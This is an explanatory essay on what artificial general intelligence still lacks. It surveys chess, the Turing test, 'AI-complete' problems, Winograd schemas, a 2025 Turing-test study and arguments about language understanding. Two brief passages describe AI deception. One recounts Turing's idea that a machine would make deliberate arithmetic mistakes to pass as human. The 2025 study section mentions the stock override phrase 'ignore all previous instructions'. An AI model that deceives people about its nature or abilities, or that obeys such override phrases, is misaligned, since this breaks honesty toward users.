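# What artificial general intelligence still lacks: past guesses and the unknown number of remaining steps

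## What it means to say that a capability is missing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, the full range of cognitive tasks a human can. AI researchers have pursued it since the field began in the 1950s, and for nearly as long they have named abilities that machines lacked and would need to reach it, such as chess, language understanding, common sense, abstract reasoning and learning on the job. Machines now have several of these abilities, but some did not bring the generality people expected, and others came from methods that experts had dismissed. A claim like "AI still lacks X" is therefore hard to check against the record until its author explains what AGI means, what sort of thing X is, and how X relates to general intelligence.

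### What counts as AGI

Most definitions of AGI compare machines with people, but they differ in what they compare. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the standard as the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. They divide human cognition into ten abilities, following a long-established theory from intelligence testing, and weight each at 10%. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Because the standard is one educated person, a machine need not match the combined expertise of a whole economy. Physical skills do not count.

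François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC tests (discussed below), judges a system more by how efficiently it learns new skills than by what it can already do. On this view, a general intelligence learns an unfamiliar task from about as little experience as a person needs. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than humans.

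A system can make progress by one of these standards and almost none by the others. A chess program whose engineers supplied all its knowledge matches people on one more cognitive task, but it shows almost nothing about learning and automates hardly any paid work. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not directly predict automation.

### How language models get their abilities

Much of the current debate is about large language models (LLMs), which power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM is a neural network, in effect a very long chain of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called weights, usually billions of them. Developers train the model first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Training changes the weights, but they normally stay fixed once the model is in use. Any new information then has to come through the context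 window, which is the text and other input the model can take into account at one time.

Pretraining comes first. The model receives a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The error at that position is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If the model gave the right token a 20% chance, the error is about 1.6; at 90% it is about 0.1. An algorithm then computes how a tiny change in each weight $w$ would alter the average error $L$, and moves every weight a small step $\eta$ in the direction that reduces it:

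$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Nobody writes in the grammar, the geography or the arithmetic; the model acquires whatever helps it predict.

Reinforcement learning comes later and trains the model with scores instead of text to copy. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program with automatic tests. A checker, a human rater or another model grades them. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Because the model generates the attempts itself, this can strengthen ways of working that no human text contains.

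Few specialists expected training models on huge amounts of human-made language and images to take AI as far as it has. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has long studied abstraction in machines, said on Quanta Magazine's podcast *The Joy of Why* in August 2026 that she "never would've dreamed" of getting here by that method alone.

### A capability, a method or a resource

AI may lack a capability, a method or a resource. It lacks a capability when no machine can do a given task, and a method when nobody knows how to make one do it. It lacks a resource when a method exists in outline but the computers, data or money to carry it out do not.

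In 1949, computer chess mainly lacked fast enough machines. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, first presented that March, sketched the approach that later chess machines followed, but no computer of the time could run it at a useful speed. John McCarthy, who helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field of AI, held the opposite view about intelligence as a whole. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) gave his opinion that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them".

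Whether a capability is missing for lack of computation or lack of ideas matters to anyone estimating when it will arrive. Forecasters can extend trends in the price of computation, with some error, but they have no such trend for ideas. It is often hard to tell from outside which is lacking, and both can be. Shannon suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a new kind of computer, in which groups of components jointly performed a function and no single component had an easily described job. He thought that inventing it might take very penetrating insights, and that the hardware would probably be ready within a decade. His description fits modern neural networks rather well, but the hardware they needed was decades away.

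### Necessity, sufficiency and barrier claims

People who name a missing capability are usually making one of three claims about it, and often more than one without separating them.

A **necessity claim** holds that AGI is impossible without X. Only a general intelligence that lacks X could refute it outright, and no machine is universally accepted as a general intelligence. People are the next best evidence. Many brilliant people play chess badly, so a general mind does not need to be good at chess. Some necessity claims are true by definition and therefore not very informative. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, a system that cannot store new memories can never score above 90%, because memory storage is one of the ten items. The more interesting version holds that other abilities depend on X and will stop improving without it. A machine that acquires those abilities while lacking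 X is evidence against this version.

A **sufficiency claim** holds that a machine with X would have general intelligence, or be very close to it. This is the easiest of the three to refute, because one machine that has X and little else is a counterexample. Researchers later used the term "AI-complete" for problems whose solution was supposed to be sufficient in this way, especially language.

A **barrier claim** is a claim that a given method can never produce a particular capability, for example that training on text cannot produce reasoning. It is refuted if the method produces that capability, though its defenders can reply, sometimes fairly, that the method has changed because developers added search, tools, or another stage of training. Barrier claims are harder to support. A method's failure so far is weak evidence, and continued failure with far more resources would be stronger evidence.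 A mathematical proof would settle the matter, but such proofs are rare and tend to cover idealised cases.

People often make sufficiency and barrier claims together. If X requires general intelligence, and method M cannot produce general intelligence, then M cannot produce X. If M does produce X, at least one of the two premises is false, but we can't tell which from the result alone. Shannon saw this in 1949. Since people generally thought that skilful chess required thinking, he wrote, a machine that played well would force us either to admit that machines can think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

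### Chess as a worked example

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three of the field's founders, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Young researchers of the time were persuaded that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour and that chess was as good a place as any to isolate them, according to a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a study of early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

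The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter put the connection more bluntly in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. Programs that could do so would be "programs of general intelligence", and one of them might decline a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. This is a sufficiency claim, and it is also a barrier claim because it rules out beating everyone with a program built only for chess.

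IBM's Deep Blue took that route. Like nearly all chess programs of its day, it searched a tree of possible moves: its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. At the end of each line, such a program applies an evaluation function, a formula that turns features of the position (material, king safety, pawn structure) into a number. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. For example, if the opponent can answer move B with replies worth 0 or +2 to the machine, the opponent will choose 0, so B is worth 0. If the first reply the program then examines to move A is worth −3, A can be worth no more than −3. That is worse than B, so the program can drop A without examining the other replies. When the program examines strong moves first, this shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, lets it look about twice as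 far ahead with the same amount of computation.

The rest was largely speed, plus a great deal of hand-coded chess knowledge. Deep Blue ran on a 30-node IBM supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, 16 per node. Its designers set out to build into the chips every evaluation term they could find in chess books, plus terms to cover the known weaknesses of computer players. In 1988, Deep Thought, an earlier machine by some of the same engineers and the first to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, examined about 700,000 positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Deep Blue at 200 million a second and its human opponent at two. At those rates, Deep Blue would examine about 36 billion positions in a three-minute move, and its opponent would examine 360.

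Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost the opening game of his first match against Deep Blue in February 1996 but won the match. He lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5 (Chabris, *Brave New Chess World*). It was the first match defeat of his career. The result surprised specialists too. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits telling an introductory AI class only the year before that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans.

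This refuted Hofstadter's sufficiency claim. After the first match, Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* had already listed things the machine could not do, such as answer "What is checkmate?" or work out whether a bishop now on a black square could ever reach a white one. It could not learn or form abstractions, and could only produce an extraordinarily good next move. Faced with Shannon's choice, almost everyone concluded that chess did not need general intelligence, rather than that Deep Blue was thinking, because it so plainly could do nothing outside chess. The barrier claim also failed, because search with a hand-built evaluation function was enough to beat the best player in the world.

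The 1997 match had no bearing on whether a general intelligence would need to abstract, plan or learn. Davis had credited Kasparov's 1996 win to abstraction, the ability to step outside the game, see where the machine was weak and exploit those weaknesses. Kasparov's loss in 1997 undercut that example but not Davis's broader point that a reasoner who can abstract can do far more than one who cannot. Davis had already allowed that a machine could win without abstraction.

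The 1958 hope is a more awkward case, because it was partly about what the builders would learn. Newell, Shaw and Simon expected that making a machine play chess well would mean finding out how intelligence works. Deep Blue's success shows that a machine can play well without its builders finding that out. McCarthy regretted this. He borrowed Alexander Kronrod's comparison of chess to the fruit fly, as a small domain for studying intellectual mechanisms, and said the field had behaved like geneticists who spent their time breeding flies for races. In his view, chess programs substituted "large amounts of computation for understanding", and better understanding would give equally strong programs that computed far less.

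Something like that happened in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and beat a leading conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions. Its training took thousands of specialised chips, so it saved computation only during play. AlphaZero had no general intelligence either, so the old view can no longer be defended by saying that Deep Blue was a special case because it relied on brute force. McCarthy also thought Go programs lacked a specific human mechanism, dividing the board into smaller positions and analysing each one separately. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with no component built to do this.

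*The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay on the blog Second Thoughts, offers a sensible explanation of why so many able people misjudged what chess requires. Until computers played chess, only people could play it, and people are general intelligences, so there was no way to see which parts of the human mind the game used. Some problems become visible only as people work on them. The makers of self-driving cars, for instance, could not encounter the difficulties of emergency scenes until their cars could handle ordinary roads. On this account, sceptics are honestly learning in some of the cases where critics accuse them of moving the goalposts. But the account fits equally well whether the list of missing capabilities is nearly finished or has hardly begun.

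### Hofstadter since Deep Blue

In February 1996, in remarks The Spokesman-Review printed after Kasparov's first match against Deep Blue, Hofstadter said, "I used to think chess required thought." He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. In James Somers's 2013 profile of him, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter says that Deep Blue plays very good chess, but "so what?" In his view, we learn nothing from it about how people play.

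Ten years later, in the 2023 interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, he told the story differently. Kasparov's defeat was an early item in a series that continued through Go, translation, answers to difficult questions and poetry. He had thought that a machine anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. Now he described his core beliefs collapsing, and thought that AI might overtake people in five years, in twenty, or at some time he could not guess. Each item in the series shows only that a machine can do that one thing, but he changed his mind because so many came so quickly.

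Hofstadter also gave up something close to a barrier claim. LLMs are feed-forward networks, in which signals pass in only one direction, and he said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network. Someone who still holds the old view could reply that although a model's computation runs one way for each token, the token then joins the input for the next step, so producing a long answer involves a loop. LLMs refute Hofstadter's expectation only if that loop doesn't count as part of the network.

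Hofstadter was still alarmed in June 2025, when he told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that an explosion of machine intelligence was "very possible". In about 1993 he had written an essay on humanity's successors called "Who will be we, in 2493?". A few years later he changed the date to 2093, and by the time of the interview he was wondering about 2033.

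### McCarthy's 1.7 Einsteins

McCarthy's estimate of how much AI still lacked became one of the field's favourite jokes. Muehlhauser traces it to a 1977 article, which quotes McCarthy as saying that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, specifically "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins to come first. McCarthy thought this would take between five and 500 years. Later retellings vary, and Guillén Torres's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* dates the remark to 1978 and adds two Maxwells and five Faradays.

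McCarthy's joke separates ideas from money and machinery and puts the ideas first. It also calls for less money and machinery than it took to build the atomic bomb. By using decimals, McCarthy mocks the idea that anyone could calculate the amounts needed. He had been less guarded earlier. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that the Stanford project began in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, and Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy's early expectations were much like Simon's.

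In a set of slides, McCarthy (2004) answered "Sure" to the question of whether AI would ever reach human level, but he had given up predicting when. In 2007 he wrote that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were necessary, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level intelligence would arrive. By the end of 1972 he was already using a range of five to 500 years, which he explained was so wide because researchers had not yet fully identified the main problems. He thought the field needed at least one major stroke of genius, after which human-level intelligence might be only a few years away, or it might need many successive discoveries.

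## Language understanding as the key gap

People use language to talk about everything they know, so a program that reads contracts, newspapers and jokes apparently cannot ignore the wider world as a chess program can. For decades, many researchers therefore believed that a machine able to understand language as well as an adult would have to be generally intelligent. The claim goes back to Alan Turing in 1950, got a technical-sounding name in the 1980s and still appeared in a well-known book in 2014, though its wording changed. Machines that converse, translate and summarise at roughly an adult's level appeared between 2020 and 2025, so the claim can now be checked against what happened.

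### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a three-player game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions, and an interrogator tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a computer in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often as before. In the version that became standard, the interrogator talks to one machine and one person, and both claim to be the human.

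Typed conversation excludes looks, voice and strength from the contest, and it lets the interrogator ask about "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. The answer to the sum comes after 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, since perfect accuracy would give it away.

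Turing was more cautious in his paper than Air Mail suggested in August 2026, when it said he believed a machine has reached human-level intelligence when we can't tell it is a machine. He thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion, and he set no threshold for human-level intelligence. He did predict that in about fifty years, an average interrogator in his imitation game would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He also didn't think a machine had to pass to count as thinking, since it might think in a way very unlike a person and play the game badly. He called this objection very strong but set it aside because it would not matter for any machine that did play well. His position is therefore closest to a claim that passing is sufficient, though for thinking rather than AGI.

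Turing's best argument for the imitation game is an imagined oral examination. In 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet from thoughts and emotions it felt, and not "by the chance fall of symbols". Turing imagined an examiner questioning the machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Real examiners use such questions to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine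 that could keep up answers like these.

Turing ended the paper undecided about whether to start with something abstract, such as chess, or to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English like a child. He thought researchers should try both. He also noticed that people often granted that machines could do many things but insisted there was some particular thing they would never do. His list of examples includes "use words properly", "learn from experience" and "do something really new". He suspected that people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were small and built for one job.

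### "AI-complete"

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s, by analogy with "NP-complete" in the theory of computation. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. One example is fitting a school's classes into a timetable with no clashes, since a finished timetable is easy to check even if finding one takes a long time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Each translation, called a reduction, is an explicit procedure that mathematicians prove correct. In 1972 Richard Karp used reductions to show that 21 well-known problems are NP-complete.

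The term "AI-complete" borrowed the idea of NP-completeness without the methods for converting one problem into another. Erik Mueller, in his 1987 dissertation on daydreaming, called daydreaming another AI-complete problem and said that solving any one problem in artificial intelligence would solve all the others. The 1991 edition of the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, defined an AI-complete problem as one whose solution presupposes human-level machine intelligence and is "in other words, just too hard". Its examples were seeing and using language as well as a human does. According to the entry, all attempts so far had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" the tasks seemed to need. A later version of the entry has the same sentence with the year changed from 1991 to 2003.

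Shapiro's *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article he revised several times from the early 1990s, gives the fullest short argument for language understanding as the key gap. He argues that people have put, or could put, virtually all human knowledge into language, and that research had shown that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge. He concludes that "a complete natural language system will also be a complete intelligent system." But he says much the same of problem solving, knowledge representation and reasoning, learning, vision and robotics. Vision qualifies only "if we take 'interpreting' broadly enough", and the argument about language similarly depends on what "complete" means. A system that must understand anything that anyone could ever write is generally intelligent almost by definition, but if it only has to hold a conversation, the conclusion needs more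 support than Shapiro gives it.

Several researchers tried to define the term exactly, and Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012) reviews some of their attempts. In 2003, Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who wanted puzzles that would keep automated programs off websites, defined a hard problem as one that no current program solves and that AI researchers agree is hard. Yampolskiy comments that this definition settles the matter by democratic consensus.

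Yampolskiy's own proposal does contain a reduction. It uses a "human oracle", a function that takes in a string of text and returns any answer a human mind could give. He calls a problem AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and a computer can quickly convert every other problem the oracle can solve into it. He argues that the Turing test meets both conditions, because the oracle answers as humans do, and any problem it can solve can be put to a contestant as a question, with the right solution as the expected reply. He then reduces the Turing test to question answering, and uses ordinary text-to-speech software to reduce question answering to understanding speech.

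This works only if the interrogator may ask anything and the contestant must answer as well as the best human would. A machine that always wins such a contest can do everything people can do in writing, because the rules require it. Karp's reductions were informative because they linked separately defined problems, whereas Yampolskiy's Turing test already contains all the other problems. Nobody has proved that a machine that passes an actual five-minute test, or translates novels well, could also do the rest of what people do. LessWrong's *AI-complete* page fairly states that people mostly use the term to convey how difficult a problem is.

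"AI-complete" also combines two properties that need not go together. An AI-complete problem may be one that nobody will solve before building a general intelligence, or one whose solution could easily be turned into a general intelligence. A problem could have only the second property if engineers solved it with a specialised method and then adapted the solution for wider use.

### Bostrom's very short step

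The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known modern version of this view in the first chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). He reports that researchers now often think common sense and natural language understanding are AI-complete at the fully human level. By this he means that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as a human adult would in all likelihood either already have one that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or be "but a very short step from such a general capability".

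The passage makes a weaker claim than people sometimes attribute to it. Bostrom is mostly explaining a common opinion, and he qualifies it with "in all likelihood". He also allows that a short step might remain, so a machine with adult language and nothing else would not immediately refute the claim. But he doesn't say whether "short" refers to years, money or new ideas.

Bostrom knew that this sort of reasoning had failed before. In the same chapter he describes how a special-purpose algorithm turned out to be enough for expert chess, and he suggests that general reasoning, or some key ability in programming, might also have a surprisingly simple solution. In a note he quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. Bostrom's "very short step" is nearly the same prediction, made about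 language instead of chess. By 2014 statistical translation programs, written by people who did not need to speak the languages, were already useful, though not good. Bostrom mentions them a few paragraphs later, but does not treat them as a sign that language might also have a simpler solution.

### The argument premise by premise

The case begins with the premise that readers need knowledge the text does not contain. The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave a famous example in 1960 while arguing that fully automatic high-quality translation was not feasible. A boy is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." An English speaker knows that this pen must be an enclosure for children, because toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens. A translator has to know this too if the target language has different words for the two kinds of pen. Bar-Hillel thought a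 machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and he considered that idea hopeless. The premise has held up well, but his conclusion about machines turned out to be wrong.

A second premise is that a reader cannot look this knowledge up in a finished list. New sentences combine facts in ways nobody has prepared for, so the reader must work out what follows from them, using reasoning that is not tied to any one subject. Long efforts to enter common-sense facts into databases by hand seemed to confirm this, since the lists were never long enough. If both premises are right, a system must be able to reason generally before it can really understand language, and no narrow method can produce that understanding.

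A language model gets its knowledge and reasoning, so far as it has them, from learning to read, so the argument is wrong to assume that somebody must supply them first. Suppose the text so far is "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", an example Melanie Mitchell uses in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. A good predictor should rate "deserved" and "expected" far above "grapes" as the next word. Grammar alone helps with some of this, but knowing something about grades and people's expectations helps more. Predicting text is a narrow task in that it has a single score, but its content is about as broad as what people have written down.

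A defender could fairly reply that such a method is therefore not narrow, and that the premises still hold. The defender may be right, but would have to give up the practical lesson people drew from the argument, which was that they would need to understand intelligence to program a computer to understand language. Developers programmed a learning procedure instead, and they still have only a limited understanding of what it produces.

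### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test built directly on these premises. He wanted something harder to bluff through than Turing's game, in which a chatbot can dodge questions, make jokes or pretend to be a child. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose work on language in the early 1970s supplied the first example. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ in one word:

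- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

The machine has to say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. People find this easy. Grammar doesn't help, because it is the same in both sentences, and a program that always picks the noun it has seen more often will get exactly one of each pair right. Levesque also wanted items that nobody could solve by counting which words occur together on the web. In the trophy example, the answer seems to depend on knowing how containers work.

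The only formal contest took place in New York in July 2016 and offered $25,000 for a program that came close to human accuracy. The opening round used 60 pronoun problems that were slightly looser than true Winograd schemas. Some had more than two possible answers, so guessing would score about 45%. The best program scored 58%, and no program qualified for the round that would have used true schemas.

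Language models then solved the problem by a method with no theory of containers in it. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google replaced the pronoun with each candidate noun and asked a model which version of the sentence was more probable. In one form of the method, for each candidate noun $c$, the score covers only the words after the pronoun:

$$S(c) = \sum_{t>k} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1},\ \text{with } c \text{ in place of the pronoun})$$

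Here $k$ is the position of the pronoun and $w_t$ is the word at position $t$. If "is too big" is more probable after "because the trophy" than after "because the suitcase", the program answers "the trophy". This method answered about 64% of a standard collection of 273 problems correctly. In late 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues released WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems written by crowd workers. They trained a language model called RoBERTa on it, which then scored 90.1% on the original 273.

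The WinoGrande team warned that scores on existing tests probably overstated machines' common sense. They had filtered out problems that a program could solve from telltale word associations, and on the rest the same model got 79%, while people got 94%. Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including organisers of the 2016 contest, later reviewed the episode in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They accept that the systems had won, and largely discuss how a test that seemed to require common-sense reasoning can be passed without it.

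RoBERTa is the clearest counterexample to the language claim. It resolved pronouns at close to the human rate, but it could not hold a conversation and was not designed to write text. Doing well on this test was therefore not enough to show general intelligence, or even general language ability. However, RoBERTa had trained on tens of thousands of similar problems. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande after seeing five examples in its prompt. Specialised training does not explain most of that score, though the test items may have leaked into GPT-4's training text.

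### The Turing test in 2025

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-player game with two groups of people: 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 workers recruited through the survey site Prolific. An interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. Every participant played eight rounds, some as interrogator and some as the human witness. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

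The machines were two strong language models of the day, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and two baselines. The baselines were GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. ELIZA served to check that the interrogators were paying attention, because a 50% result could also mean that they were all guessing. The program delayed each message by roughly 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing.

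Some of the models received only short instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, with details of the game and recent news. Others also received a persona, a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who liked internet culture and video games, didn't know much about the world and usually answered in fewer than five words. The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human.

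| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 and Llama passed with the persona by the usual standard, which is that interrogators can't reliably pick out the human. Turing's own forecast was easier to meet. He expected interrogators to be right no more than 70% of the time, which means a win rate of at least 30%, and both models reached that overall even without the persona. His forecast was about 25 years too early and far too low on the size of the machine. He wrote that he would be surprised if good play needed more than a billion bits of storage. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which at 16 bits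 each take up about 6,500 times that much.

GPT-4.5 passed with a 73% win rate, but a model that people could not tell from a person would win only half the time. An interrogator who reversed every verdict in those games would have been right 73% of the time. People were therefore detecting a real difference between the model and the human witnesses, but they took it as a sign of humanity. Llama's 56% is closer to the 50% expected of an indistinguishable model, though it is an average across two groups of interrogators whose results differed by nearly 20 points.

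The interrogators also used the game differently from how Turing imagined. They made small talk in 61% of games and probed opinions, feelings and humour in half, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited writing style or the flow of the chat. The most accurate interrogators said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or tried a stock trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that it did not know something. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect from an AI.

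Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence. They resist the idea that the models won by tricks alone, since a machine has to seem more human than the person it is up against. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the competition demanded much. A bored teenager typing four words at a time gives an interrogator very little to examine. Turing's questions about a sonnet would have been a harder test of language, though leading chatbots of 2026 can pass that too, including the distinction between Christmas and a typical winter's day. Jones and Bergen's results are better evidence that people cannot detect a machine in a short chat than that the machine understands what it writes.

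### The octopus and the case against understanding

Some linguists and AI researchers think that language models never learned to understand language, so their success doesn't show what that ability would bring. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the most influential argument of this kind in 2020, in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which concerns something outside language. Understanding an expression means working out that intention from it. A system trained only on text is given many expressions but never the intentions behind them, so, they argue, it cannot learn the relation.

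They illustrate this with a very intelligent octopus. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable, which the octopus taps. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how one person will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles everyday chat well. When the remaining islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus can send back the sort of praise it has seen before, though it has no idea how to build one. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to use some sticks for defence, the octopus has nothing useful to send, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to.

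One reply to this barrier claim is that meaning depends less on pointing at things than the claim assumes. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and that a text-trained network could learn those relations without contact with the objects. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, goes further. In a 2023 interview that Mitchell quotes in The Yale Review, he said that a network trained to predict text accurately is "learning a world model", including people's hopes and motivations. In his view, the world shapes the text people write, so a network that predicts the text well enough has to learn something about that world.

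In 2021, William Merrill and colleagues tried to settle part of the dispute by proof. They asked whether a learner could work out which expressions mean the same thing from assertions, such as lines in a computer program stating that one expression equals another. They proved that it could in languages where an expression has the same value wherever it appears, but that the task can become impossible for any algorithm when the value changes with context. Human languages depend on context, so the result gives Bender and Koller some support. That support is limited because the proof concerns exact recovery of meaning in formal languages, and people understand each other without that exactness.

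The octopus argument has done badly as a forecast of behaviour. Current chatbots give sensible advice about sticks when presented with the bear problem. A defender can object that the web is full of advice about bears, while the cable carried none. But the argument was supposed to be about the kind of data, and adding more text does not change the kind. Looking up old advice also cannot explain how models in 2026 produced correct proofs of mathematical statements that nobody had proved before.

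Developers have also changed how they train models. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn meaning if its training connected text with something outside it. The leading models of 2026 train on images as well as text, and learn from whether their code passes tests, so their abilities do not directly refute a claim about training on text alone. GPT-3, trained on text in 2020, is a fairer case. It was far more capable than the octopus story suggests but much less reliable than its successors, which gives some support to both sides.

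Bender and Koller could still say that a system can behave perfectly and mean nothing. Jefferson took a similar position in 1949, and Turing replied that we have only behaviour to go on with other people too. Whoever is right, this report defines AGI by what a system can do, so a kind of understanding that makes no difference to any task cannot be what AGI lacks.

Mitchell has a different objection, which experiments can test. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* reports that, for her, the core of understanding is "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation". In 2024 she and Martha Lewis gave GPT models puzzles such as this one: if abcd changes to abce, what does ijkl change to? The models answered ijkm, as people do. When Mitchell and Lewis shuffled the alphabet or replaced it with symbols, people still did well, but the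 models did much worse. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, and that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved the altered puzzles. If so, the models had understood the rule but couldn't apply it reliably.

Mitchell's more recent essay in The Yale Review describes what people now call jagged intelligence. A model that excels at advanced mathematics can fail at a primary-school problem, or answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. In one of her examples, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, and the size of the five kiwis is irrelevant. Researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when they added such remarks. Those models are old by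 the standard of December 2026, so the puzzle is weak evidence about current ones. The broader complaint has more force, because an adult who understands a problem can usually still solve it when someone adds an irrelevant detail. "As well as a human adult" was therefore never quite true of the models that failed this way. But this is an argument about reliability, and it doesn't show a limit on how reliable text-trained systems can become.

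### Language without general intelligence

On another view, the models understand language well enough, and people were wrong about which other abilities would come with it. The scale of Hendrycks and colleagues offers some direct evidence. Reading and writing is one of its ten abilities, and GPT-5 got full marks for it but 57% overall. If those marks are even roughly right, a machine can read and write like a well-educated adult while lacking much of what such an adult can do, and understanding language is not enough for general intelligence.

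In a 2022 essay quoted by The Yale Review, Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence." Their claim differs from the octopus argument because it concerns what people learn outside language. Someone can therefore agree with it and still accept that a text-trained system knows what words mean. Mitchell, who shares much of their view, stresses that humans have bodies, seek out information and care about the consequences of what they do. These features distinguish how people learn, but it takes a further argument to show that a machine needs them for any particular task.

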